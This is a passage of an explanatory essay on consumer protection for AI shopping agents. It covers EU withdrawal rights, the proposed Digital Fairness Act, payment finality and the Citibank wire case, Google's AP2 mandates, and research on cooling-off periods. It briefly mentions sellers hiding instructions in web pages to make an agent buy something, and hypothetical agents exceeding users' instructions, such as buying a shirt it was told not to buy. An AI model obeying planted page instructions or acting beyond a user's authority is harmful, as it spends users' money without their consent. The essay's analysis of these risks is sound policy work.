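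The first reason still applies when an agent does the shopping, and is probably stronger, since the consumer may not even have seen the product page. The effect of sales pressure is harder to judge. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, expects that agents may resist nagging and countdown timers better than people do, but calls this benefit unproven. Agents also have weaknesses that people lack. A seller could alter an image in a way no human would notice, or hide instructions in a page that cause the agent to buy something. A consumer can withdraw from such a purchase without discovering the trick.

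Busch finds little in EU consumer law on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong product or exceeds a spending limit. The right of withdrawal also makes it unnecessary to settle that question within the 14 days, because the consumer can return the goods without giving a reason.

The main objection to cooling-off periods is that other customers pay for the returns. Suppose a shop sells 100 jackets online and 25 come back. If each return costs the shop €12 in outbound delivery, inspection and markdowns, the total is €300, or €4 on each of the 75 jackets that customers keep. Customers who never return anything also pay the €4, as do those who buy the jacket in the shop at the same price, although they have no statutory right to withdraw.

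One reply is that the right works like insurance, which benefits even people who never claim. A cautious buyer may order a jacket online only because she can return it. By default, buyers also pay their own return postage, so those who return goods bear some of the cost. But the shop could offer a lower price to customers who give up the right, and many would sensibly accept. This is a fairly good argument against making the right compulsory for ordinary online shopping, but a poor one for doorstep sales, where a salesman who can pressure someone into buying a vacuum cleaner can also pressure her into signing a waiver.

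Agents could strengthen the objection. A person who orders a jacket in four sizes is discouraged by having to fill in three return forms. If an agent handles the paperwork, she only has to post the parcels. Sellers would then pass the extra cost on to all customers, unless they charged for returns or found ways to stop mistaken orders earlier.

### When there is no button to press

Some shopping agents open a website and click through it as a person would. Others use an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests directly to another. Busch points out that agents using an API never encounter a button or a prominent notice, so traders cannot comply with rules that require one.

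The gap affects the start of a contract as well as the end. Under Article 8(2) of the directive, a consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge that she has to pay, typically by pressing a button labeled for that purpose. If the trader does not arrange this, the order does not bind her. According to Busch, it remains unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement or the consumer must give it herself. A seller that accepts orders through an API therefore risks shipping goods to consumers who are not bound by their orders.

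Busch asks whether the law should require a "withdrawal API" alongside the withdrawal button, but does not specify a design. The steps in Article 11a suggest one in which the agent sends the contract's reference number, confirms the request and receives a dated acknowledgement. The API would be more useful if the seller's system could also report, before the purchase, whether the right of withdrawal applies and when it ends. Tool labels such as the Model Context Protocol's hints leave out this information.

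A withdrawal API would need its own safeguards, because an agent can also withdraw by mistake. If it cancels the order for the last chair in stock, or for one whose price has since doubled, the consumer may be unable to buy it again on the same terms. The confirmation step in Article 11a protects a person who presses the wrong button, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will also confirm the withdrawal.

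Busch would eventually build such duties into the technical standards that agents and sellers share, an approach he calls "compliance by protocol". A seller's system could then block a sale until the required information had been transmitted. He thinks this has to wait until it is clearer which standards will prevail, and that the Commission should first explain how the existing rules apply to agents. Still, he considers regulating too late a greater risk at present than regulating too early. His paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and all three have a stake in these rules, although Busch writes in a personal capacity.

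Besides cancellation after the purchase, Busch suggests mandatory "circuit-breakers" for agents that buy within limits the consumer set earlier, with nobody reviewing each purchase. The agent would have to obtain renewed human confirmation above a certain transaction value or for certain product categories. He does not specify the value or the categories.

Article 16 could supply the categories of purchase that need the consumer's confirmation. A €500 threshold would stop an agent from ordering a €900 sofa, which the consumer can return, but allow a €300 hotel booking that she can't cancel. Requiring confirmation for purchases without a withdrawal right would cover the hotel booking. The value threshold would still be useful for the sofa if returning it is expensive, since the buyer normally pays for return transport.

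### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Articles 26 and 27 deal with software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, explains that Article 26 would apply to traders that offer such software to consumers, whether it is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that simple tools with fixed rules may count, and that the software stays covered even if the user approves every purchase.

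On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- she confirms every contract
- she confirms only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as those above a maximum price
- the agent makes contracts without asking her

She could change the setting at any time. Before asking her to confirm, the agent would have to give her key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

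This is milder than the circuit-breaker Busch suggested, because the law would impose his threshold, whereas Article 26 lets the consumer choose her own or have none. The settings also do not depend on whether she could withdraw afterwards. A consumer who picks the third setting gets no checks on either a returnable chair or a hotel room she cannot cancel, so a provider that wants to treat the two differently will have to build that in itself.

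The proposal does override the user's choice in one situation, when the agent's provider is paid for suggesting a contract or has another conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose the conflict and get her confirmation. According to Legal 500, a provider funded by subscriptions could let its agent act alone, but one funded by commissions would have to interrupt the user for each purchase that involves a conflict. The rule protects her against conflicts of interest but not against mistakes, such as an agent misreading a date.

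According to Legal 500, the proposal's recitals confirm that a consumer keeps her rights when she uses an agent, even one that acts without confirmation. She would keep the 14-day right of withdrawal where the directive grants it. Article 27 would relax information duties when both sides of a sale are automated. The details of that change matter for withdrawal, because the length of the right depends on whether the seller gave notice of it, and the consumer may never see a notice that reaches only the agent.

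The withdrawal function is in the Consumer Rights Directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) refers to a companion proposal that would amend that directive to reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection.

Early opinions differ. Dolejš reports that Busch considers the two articles the most innovative part of the proposal, but also that the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so Busch is hardly neutral. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

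None of this is law yet. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force. Article 26 excludes financial services, so its three settings would not cover an agent that takes out a loan for its user.

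## When a payment becomes final

A consumer who returns a €300 desk chair has a right to a refund, but how easily she gets it depends partly on how she paid. If the seller ignores her, she can dispute a credit card charge with the card issuer, but she has to pursue the seller herself if she sent an instant transfer. The difference comes from the rules of the payment rail, the system that carries the money, and especially from the point at which they make a payment final. After that, the payer cannot revoke it alone.

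### The stages of a transfer

Suppose the office agent pays a new supplier $20,000 by wire, the usual way to move a large sum between US banks on the same day. The agent sends the user's bank an instruction naming the amount and the supplier's account. The bank accepts the instruction by sending its own order to the supplier's bank. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then settles the payment by moving $20,000 from one bank's account to the other's. Once the supplier's bank accepts the payment for its customer, the user's debt to the supplier is paid. On the Federal Reserve's wire system, settlement and finality happen at practically the same moment.

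Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every US state has adopted, treats a wire transfer as a chain of separate orders, each from a sender to a bank. A sender can cancel an order for any reason if the notice arrives in time. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* requires that the bank have a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice before it accepts the order, which a program may do within seconds.

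Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, if the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, a cancellation also has no effect unless it passes that procedure or the bank agrees to it. A firm could easily let an agent send wires when nobody on duty has the credentials to cancel them.

BankersOnline's *Reversing a Domestic Wire Transfer* (2006) explains that once the user's bank has accepted a payment order, the user can cancel it only if the bank agrees or the rules of the transfer system allow it. The user's bank must also cancel the order it sent onward. Once the supplier's bank has accepted that order, Article 4A allows cancellation only if the original order was unauthorized or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone who was not entitled to the money, or paid too much. Buying the wrong thing does not qualify, because the supplier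 was entitled to the price of what the agent ordered. Unless the sender and the bank have agreed otherwise, the sender must also cover the bank's expenses for an attempted cancellation, including reasonable legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) calls these rules "quite bank-friendly" in its discussion of a Pennsylvania law firm that a hacker tricked into wiring $580,000 to a nonexistent client.

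### Why banks want finality

The supplier can spend the $20,000 as soon as it reaches its bank, and may use it to pay wages that afternoon. If the user's bank could take the money back the next day, the supplier's bank would have to recover it from a supplier that had already spent it. Banks would protect themselves by making all customers wait before spending incoming money.

Banks depend on one another's payments in the same way, but for much larger amounts. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt after other banks had paid it Deutsche marks in currency trades. Those banks were relying on the dollars Herstatt owed them in return, which never came. Partly to contain such failures, a 1998 EU directive prevents the administrator of an insolvent bank from unwinding transfers that have already entered a protected payment system.

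Finality therefore places the loss from a mistake on the sender, who is usually in the best position to prevent it. With card payments, by contrast, merchants accept that a charge may be reversed months later, and in exchange people are willing to buy from shops they have never heard of.

### Citibank's $900 million mistake

A payment can be final even though the recipient has to give the money back. One example is a payment Citibank made in August 2020, when it was handling a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of the lenders. Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. According to the Second Circuit's *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), the easiest way to do this in the bank's software was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, and to direct the $894 million principal to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

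To keep the principal inside the bank, Citibank staff had to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. Three people had to approve the transaction, and all three did because they shared the same wrong belief about the fields. The software then warned that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. The employee clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

He found the error at about nine the next morning, and that afternoon Citibank began asking for its money back. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. Citibank sued, and the trial judge promptly ordered them not to dispose of the money while the case continued.

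A person who receives money by mistake normally has to return it, unless she has relied on the payment so heavily that returning it would be unjust. The lenders invoked an exception called discharge for value, which Judge Park, concurring in *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), describes as a narrow defense. Under this exception, a creditor may keep a mistaken payment that pays off a debt it is owed, if the creditor did not cause the mistake by a false statement and had no notice of the mistake.

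New York's highest court had adopted the exception in Banque Worms v BankAmerica (1991). In that case a company told its bank to repay a loan that was due, then changed its mind. The bank sent the lender nearly $2 million anyway, and the lender kept it.

In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ruled for Revlon's lenders on the same basis. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, and he found that the lenders had no notice of the mistake when the payments arrived.

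The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed this in September 2022 for two independent reasons. First, the loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders had no right to the principal yet, whereas the loan in Banque Worms had been due. Second, the lenders had enough warning signs that they were required to ask whether the payment was a mistake, and none of the ten managers called Citibank or Revlon. Revlon had to give three business days' notice before repaying early, and nobody had received any. The statements that Citibank sent with the money mentioned only interest. Investors considered Revlon so close to collapse that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and most of the defendants had just authorized a lawsuit alleging that it was insolvent. An employee at Allstate, one of the managers, had written "Could this be a mistake?",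 though she testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the funds.

The case for the lenders was stronger than this list suggests. A payment that matches a debt to the penny is normally a repayment, and finality would be worth much less to recipients if they had to investigate every surprising wire. But the warning signs here were extreme, and a phone call would have taken little effort with $500 million at stake. Errors of this size were also known to happen. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five other mistaken wires of hundreds of millions of dollars reported since 2014. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) quotes Judge Pierre Leval's opinion as calling the lenders' gain a "huge windfall".

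The exception can matter for much smaller sums. Suppose an accountant's agent pays client A's overdue $5,000 bill from client B's account. The supplier can probably keep the money under the New York rule, because the debt was due and nothing looked wrong. Client B then has to recover the $5,000 from client A or the accountant. If the agent instead pays the same bill twice, the second payment discharges no debt, so the supplier normally has to return it.

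Citibank had about the best conditions for recovery anyone could expect. It knew who had the money, the recipients were solvent professional firms, and a court froze the funds within days. It still needed two years and an appeal to establish its right to more than half of the principal.

### Five payment rails

The table uses US rules and assumes that the payer is a consumer, since businesses have fewer statutory protections.

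| Rail | Who can stop or reverse it, and until when | Grounds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The cardholder, by a written dispute within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge; card network rules often allow about 120 days | Unauthorized use, a wrong amount, or goods that did not arrive as agreed | Usually the merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the cardholder |
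| Debit card | The account holder, generally within 60 days of the statement | Unauthorized or incorrect transfers; non-delivery only under network rules | The bank or merchant if the claim succeeds, apart from the holder's share |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The payer, until the bank accepts; for some mistakes the bank can attempt a reversal afterwards | Any reason before acceptance, then only errors such as a duplicate | The payer, unless the transfer was unauthorized or the recipient returns the money |
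| Instant transfer | In practice nobody, after a few seconds; the payer's bank can ask for the money back | The recipient's consent, or a claim that the transfer was unauthorized | The payer, unless the transfer was unauthorized |
| Blockchain | On some networks the sender, until a block includes the payment | None after that | The sender |

The stages of a credit card payment come in a different order from those of a wire. The issuer approves the charge within seconds, the merchant receives the money days later, and the cardholder can dispute the charge long after that. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, lets the cardholder withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, for at most 90 days. If the cardholder wins, the issuer normally recovers the money from the merchant's bank through a chargeback, a reversal under the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard.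 The merchant can contest the chargeback, for example with proof of delivery.

With a debit card, the money has already left the holder's account. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, generally gives the bank ten business days to investigate an error. The bank can take longer if it provisionally returns the money. After a theft, the holder can lose at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if she reports it later. If she ignores a statement for more than 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes from then on.

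Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* describes a similar division in the UK. Credit card issuers commonly suspend a disputed charge and stop charging interest on it, so they carry the short-term risk. People who pay by debit card or transfer have already handed over the money and have to try to get it back.

Most ordinary US transfers, such as wages and bills, travel in batches through a network called ACH. Under its rules, the sending bank can try to reverse a payment within five banking days if it was a duplicate, had the wrong amount or went to the wrong account. The attempt fails if the recipient has already emptied the account. Transfers through instant systems, such as the Federal Reserve's FedNow, are completed in seconds, at any hour, and are final, with no similar period for reversal.

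No bank can reverse a payment on a blockchain. Computers in the network group payments into blocks, each linked to the one before, so changing a payment means rewriting its block and every later one. Finality on bitcoin is therefore a matter of probability. Its pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated in 2008 that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power would have about a 20% chance of reversing a payment after one block and a 0.02% chance after six, which take around an hour.

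Stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them for ordinary currency, are a partial exception. Some issuers can freeze the tokens at an address, which helps if the victim and the authorities act before a thief moves them. Quoine reversed B2C2's trades by changing entries in its own books, which would not have worked if B2C2 had already withdrawn the bitcoin to its own address.

### Irrevocability in the EU

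The payer's right to cancel ends earlier under EU law than under Article 4A. She generally can't revoke a payment order once her bank has received it, even if the bank hasn't acted on it. After that she needs the bank's agreement, and also the payee's if the payee initiated the payment.

A payer can revoke a payment order for a future date without anyone's consent until the end of the business day before the agreed date. If an agent schedules a supplier's payment for Thursday instead of sending it on Monday, its user has until the end of business on Wednesday to cancel. The user loses nothing by waiting if the invoice isn't due until Friday. US customers can get much the same protection if their bank doesn't accept a scheduled order until the day of payment.

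A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current law. Better Regulation's *Irrevocability of a payment order* (2023) reproduces the European Commission's original proposal, which kept the rule that an order becomes irrevocable on receipt. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a final vote in Parliament is due on 14 December and that the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. The current rules will therefore probably apply until late 2028.

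The main change for fraud victims applies when a criminal pretends to be the customer's own bank, using a phone number or address that appears to be the bank's. If the criminal manipulates a consumer into paying, the bank must refund the full amount, provided she tells the bank promptly and reports the fraud to the police. The bank has 15 business days to pay or to explain its refusal in writing, and can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. A payment to someone posing as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser does not qualify, and the law still treats it as authorized.

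Banks will also have to check that the payee's name matches the account number on every credit transfer, as banks in the euro area have done for euro transfers since October 2025. Although the check would catch an account number mistyped by an agent, it would miss a payment on a false invoice if the criminal had opened the account in the name on the invoice.

Another provision lets customers cap their payments, and by default a higher cap takes effect only after a four-hour delay. This would be useful if a criminal took control of an agent with access to the banking app, because removing the delay is also subject to the delay.

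### Authorized and still wrong

All these refund rules depend heavily on whether the customer authorized the payment. That works well for a stolen card, but the typical complaint about an agent concerns a payment the customer did authorize. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to plan a family vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

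Under US law, a consumer probably bears the loss when an AI agent exceeds its permission to use her debit card. According to the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone her card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and coworkers in mind, and software may not count as a "person". But if the agent is only a tool, the consumer probably made the transfer herself, so she would still bear the loss.

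The corresponding test for credit cards is whether the card's user had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant that receives a valid card from the customer's own shopping agent has good reason to assume authority. The right to dispute goods that did not arrive "as agreed" does not help either, because the goods match what the agent agreed to. The advantage of a credit card is therefore large when a seller cheats but small when the agent misunderstands the customer.

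Current EU law comes closer to addressing the problem in one narrow case. If a consumer authorizes a payment through a merchant without fixing the exact amount, and the merchant then charges more than she could reasonably have expected, she has eight weeks to ask her bank for a refund. The bank judges the amount against her past spending and the terms of the contract, among other things. This could help if she authorized a hotel to charge for extras and it took €900, but not if it charged the expected price for the wrong weekend.

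Deception makes the classification harder. In the UK, banks must reimburse most consumers whom a criminal tricks into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. Coyle points out that this regime assumes that the criminal deceived a human. If a criminal deceives the agent instead, the payment may still be legally authorized even though the consumer made no decision. Standards such as reasonable care and gross negligence are also hard to apply to the consumer, since the only mistake may have been the software's.

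A user whose agent makes a mistaken payment might seek compensation from the company that built the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, covers software and makes defects easier to prove. But it does not cover purely financial losses, the usual result of a mistaken payment. The UK has no comparable regime for AI services, according to Coyle, so losses tend to stay with users and payment providers rather than developers.

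PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman would ask which party can prevent the harm most cheaply. She cites the card industry's switch to chips, when the networks made whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This gave both a strong reason to upgrade.

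By that test, the provider is a good candidate when its model misreads a clear date, because it can test the model on thousands of bookings, while the bank and the merchant see only a valid payment and order. It is a worse candidate when the user asked for "somewhere near the beach" and dislikes the result. If providers had to refund every disappointing purchase, they would either charge careful users for careless ones or ask for approval so often that the agent saved little time. Someone therefore has to establish what the user asked for, and payment records can help.

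### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the AI company records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

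The retailer accepted the order because the agent held a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for shopping in general. The AI company's system never passed on the restriction for this task.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records that let others verify who approved them and detect later changes. In the design Google announced, an intent mandate records the user's request and a cart mandate records the exact items and price.

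If the user is shopping with the agent, she reviews the final cart and signs it. If she delegates the task, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale, she signs an intent mandate in advance that sets limits on price and timing, and the agent completes the cart once those conditions are met.

A signed cart is good evidence against a user who says she never agreed to the price, and a signed intent mandate with a $30 limit is equally good evidence against an agent that spent $45. The shirt order would also be easier to resolve if the merchant required a mandate permitting a purchase, because the agent would not have one.

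AP2 does little to solve the vacation problem. As Wagman writes, a signature can prove what the user authorized but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest. The mandate also has to express her request as limits that software can check. If the agent misreads "the weekend after school ends" and she approves a structured summary with the wrong dates, the record contains her signature on the mistake. Similarly, each of Citibank's three approvals confirmed the same misunderstanding.

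Limits would be more useful if they recorded trade-offs and conditions as well as prices, as Wagman suggests. Software can check a condition such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" if merchants label their fares, but it can check "near the beach" only if the condition specifies a distance. Even a perfect record only establishes what happened. No rule yet determines how the user, the AI provider, the merchant and the bank should share the loss.

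Legislation has also focused on records. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to log their actions as they happen, and would direct a US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect different companies' systems.

Some products avoid the question for now by keeping a person involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout.

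### Ranking the rails

The financial vocabulary of Hsu and colleagues classes every movement of funds as irreversible. This default is safe for a bank but hides the differences between payment rails. Suppose an agent buys a $600 chair from an unfamiliar shop that accepts no returns. The purchase could go wrong in two ways, and each gives a different ranking on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

| Rail | The shop never ships the chair | The agent ordered the wrong chair |
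|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Compensable, through a dispute | Hard to recover, since the shop has to agree |
| Debit card | Usually compensable under network rules, but the buyer is out of pocket meanwhile | Hard to recover |
| Transfer scheduled for a later day | Restorable until the cutoff, then hard to recover | Restorable until the cutoff, if the shop has not acted on the order; then hard to recover |
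| Instant transfer | Hard to recover; irreversible if the shop was a fraud | Hard to recover |
| Blockchain | Irreversible, unless the shop chooses to refund | Irreversible, unless the shop chooses to refund |

"Restorable" here refers only to the money. Cancelling the transfer does not cancel the order, so the buyer may still owe the shop $600 for a chair she doesn't want.

Credit cards protect buyers best against a dishonest seller, because a buyer who discovers the problem weeks later can often still dispute the payment. A scheduled transfer can protect better than a card against the agent's own mistakes if the user reviews pending payments every evening. An instant transfer to a long-standing supplier adds little risk of either kind, but one to a stranger belongs near the bottom of the table.

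The payment rail also limits how much an agent can lose. PYMNTS points out that an agent sent to make one purchase may have access to far more of the user's bank account than it needs. A separate card with a $700 limit is enough to buy the chair and caps the loss if someone hijacks the agent.

Sellers have reason to steer buyers away from cards, because card payments bring fees and chargebacks. Suppose the shop offers 3% off for an instant transfer, which saves $18. If a card dispute would recover $540 on average when the chair never arrives, the discount is worth taking only if the chance of non-delivery is below 18/540, or one in thirty. That chance is probably lower for an established retailer and could easily be higher for a shop that opened last week. An agent told only to find the lowest price would take the discount from either shop.

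## Whether mandated delays change what people do

Cooling-off rights, waiting periods and bank holds all rest on the idea that people make fewer mistakes when they have more time. Suppose a man wants to send $20,000 to an investment adviser he met online, and his bank makes him wait until tomorrow. He might then keep his money for any of three reasons:

- overnight his excitement fades, and he decides that the promised returns are absurd
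- his daughter or a bank employee tells him that the adviser is a fraud
- the bank wants him to come back in person, and he can't get another morning off work

Reflection, new information and the extra trip would each lead the bank to record one fewer transfer. Reflection and new information mostly stop payments that would have been mistakes, but the extra trip stops anyone too busy to make it, and would have stopped this man even if the adviser had been honest.

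Most studies of delay measure only whether people went through with something, so they can't easily separate these effects. The distinction matters for AI agents because a delay may have some of these effects on software but not others.

### Time without advice or errands

Laboratory experiments come closest to testing reflection alone, since nobody advises the participants and waiting takes them little effort. Several use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people still reject low offers, often because the offers make them angry.

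Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011) that fewer than 20% of players accepted a low offer when they answered immediately, but 60 to 80% accepted one after waiting about ten minutes.

Studies with longer waits have not consistently found the same result. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001) made players wait an hour and found no effect on rejections. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) ran the game online with a 24-hour wait. Rejections fell when players divided lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they divided ordinary amounts of cash. The effect probably depends on details of the setting that nobody has identified, because if time alone calmed people down, an hour should work at least as well as ten minutes.

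Whether the players who waited chose better is also debatable. They went home with more money, but a buyer who always accepts a poor final offer after waiting will keep getting poor final offers. The experiment shows that a delay can change a decision, but it does not show that a delay prevents mistakes.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) studied impatience instead of anger. They ran several experiments, including a field study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which people chose between rewards at different times. Their waiting period separates learning about the options from choosing between them. For example, someone might learn on Monday that on Tuesday she can choose either $20 immediately or $30 a week later. Waiting periods led people to give substantially less weight to getting something immediately.

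Economists' models of impatience often assume that people discount a reward according to how far off it is, and sometimes add an extra penalty for anything that isn't immediate. Imas and colleagues report that neither model can explain the effect of waiting. The waiting period also had a larger effect than having people plan their choices for future dates, which makes deliberation a plausible explanation.

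*When waiting to choose increases patience* (Dai and Fishbach, 2013) links the patience people gain by waiting to perceived value, since people who have waited for something tend to value it more. If that is right, a delay could make a buyer keener on a bad purchase as well as a good one.

### The right that few buyers use

Very few American buyers cancel doorstep purchases, although withdrawal rights, too, should give buyers time to reconsider once the salesman has left.

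*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a 2010 telephone survey of US businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period, mostly home improvement contractors and some gyms. Sovern's assistants called 1,875 businesses, of which 200 agreed to answer and 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among those 155, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the share below 1%. Only 3% reported that a tenth or more of their buyers cancelled. These figures are sellers' recollections, and only about one business in nine took part, but two older surveys for the Federal Trade Commission also suggest that few buyers cancel. In one, from 1981, 100 sales executives estimated that customers had cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

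The other 1981 survey suggests why. None of its more than 1,400 respondents had used the right to cancel, though many had recently bought something from a doorstep seller or at a sales party. About 82% of the buyers said their purchase had arrived after the three days were over, so they had time to reflect but no new information about what they had bought. Only seven had been dissatisfied before it arrived.

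People return goods far more often when they have them in hand. Sovern cites an industry figure that puts returns at 8.77% of US retail sales in 2012, but he warns against reading much into the comparison because store returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud. University of Bamberg researchers found that German online shoppers, whose 14-day EU withdrawal period starts at delivery, returned about a quarter of their parcels in 2021. That figure doesn't measure use of the legal right either, because many shops accept returns for longer than the law requires and clothes that don't fit account for a large share of returns. Still, differences in temperament can't easily explain the gap between a fraction of 1% and a quarter, so seeing the goods probably matters more than having three days to cancel.

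Reminders also seem to affect whether buyers cancel. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% told Sovern that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller said he avoided the subject because raising it "may induce a cancellation". The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but sellers chose whether to mention the right, and those who did may have had more relaxed policies or more hesitant customers.

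Contact from the seller also made a difference in an Australian study. Harrison writes in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A cooling-off period therefore has more effect when the seller asks this question at the end. Customers may stick with a purchase partly because people like to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to, a tendency that Hoeppner discusses in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*.

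Buyers might cancel rarely because the right to cancel deters bad sales or because everyone ignores it, and a survey of cancellations can't distinguish the two. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern raised the possibility that sellers offer better deals because buyers can back out, which would leave buyers with less reason to do so. When the Federal Trade Commission was considering its rule in the early 1970s, several state officials told it that complaints had dropped sharply after their states passed similar laws, but other witnesses had seen no such change. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the right had cost them little or nothing.

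### When the delay needs a second trip

US abortion laws offer an unusually direct way to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of extra effort. Many states have required women to receive certain information and then wait, usually for 24 hours, before an abortion. Some states let women get the information remotely, for example by telephone, so they needed only one trip. Others required an in-person appointment first, which meant two trips. In 2018, 15 states had one-trip waits and 11 had two-trip waits.

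Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, compared changes in abortions and births between 1992 and 2018 in states that introduced mandatory waits before an abortion and states that did not. Waits that required only one trip to the provider had no substantial lasting effect. Waits that required two trips reduced abortions by 8.9%, raised births by 1.5%, and increased the share of the remaining abortions that took place in the second trimester by 19.1%. If women had been using the time to reconsider, the number of trips should not have mattered so much.

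This argument has a gap, because two-trip laws also required face-to-face counseling, which might persuade more people than a telephone call. Myers's other results make that unlikely. Among women aged 15 to 29, two-trip waits raised births by 2.3% in the counties closest to a provider and by 7.8% in those farthest away. Distance makes a second trip more expensive but has no obvious connection with how persuasive a counselor is. The effect was also larger in counties with high poverty or unemployment, whereas Myers had reasoned that second thoughts should lead more women to continue a pregnancy in good economic times.

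Surveys of patients also suggest that abortion waiting periods change few minds. According to studies that Myers cites, about 90% of women were confident of their decision when they first contacted a provider. In a Utah study of 500 women, fewer than 5% said that the information visit and the wait had made them less certain, and most of these were among the few who had felt conflicted at the start. In Tennessee, researchers estimated that the extra day added $282 to the cost of an abortion. The delay therefore mainly stopped women who could not afford the second trip, whether or not they had doubts.

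China's cooling-off period for divorce combines several effects that American researchers were partly able to separate. Since January 2021, couples divorcing by agreement at a registry office have had to wait 30 days, during which either spouse can withdraw the application. They must then collect the certificate together within another 30 days, or the application lapses. Registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to about 2.1 million in 2021, while divorces through the courts rose from roughly 600,000 to 700,000.

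A fall of that size is weaker evidence that couples reconsider than it appears, because some had hurried to finish before the law took effect, and the figures don't show what happened to the rest. One couple may have reconciled, another may have missed the appointment, and in a third the husband may have used the 30 days to block a divorce that his wife still wanted. In the last case, a second person uses the time, but to serve his own interests rather than to correct a mistake of hers. She can still go to court, which is slower and more expensive.

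### Waiting for a gun

Waiting periods for gun purchases are the mandated delays with the highest stakes and the most research. Someone who wants a gun while furious or suicidal may feel differently a few days later, so these laws seem a good place to look for the effects of reflection.

In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied every change in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They compared the trend in gun deaths in each state that changed its law with the trend elsewhere, adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides and 7 to 11% fewer gun suicides.

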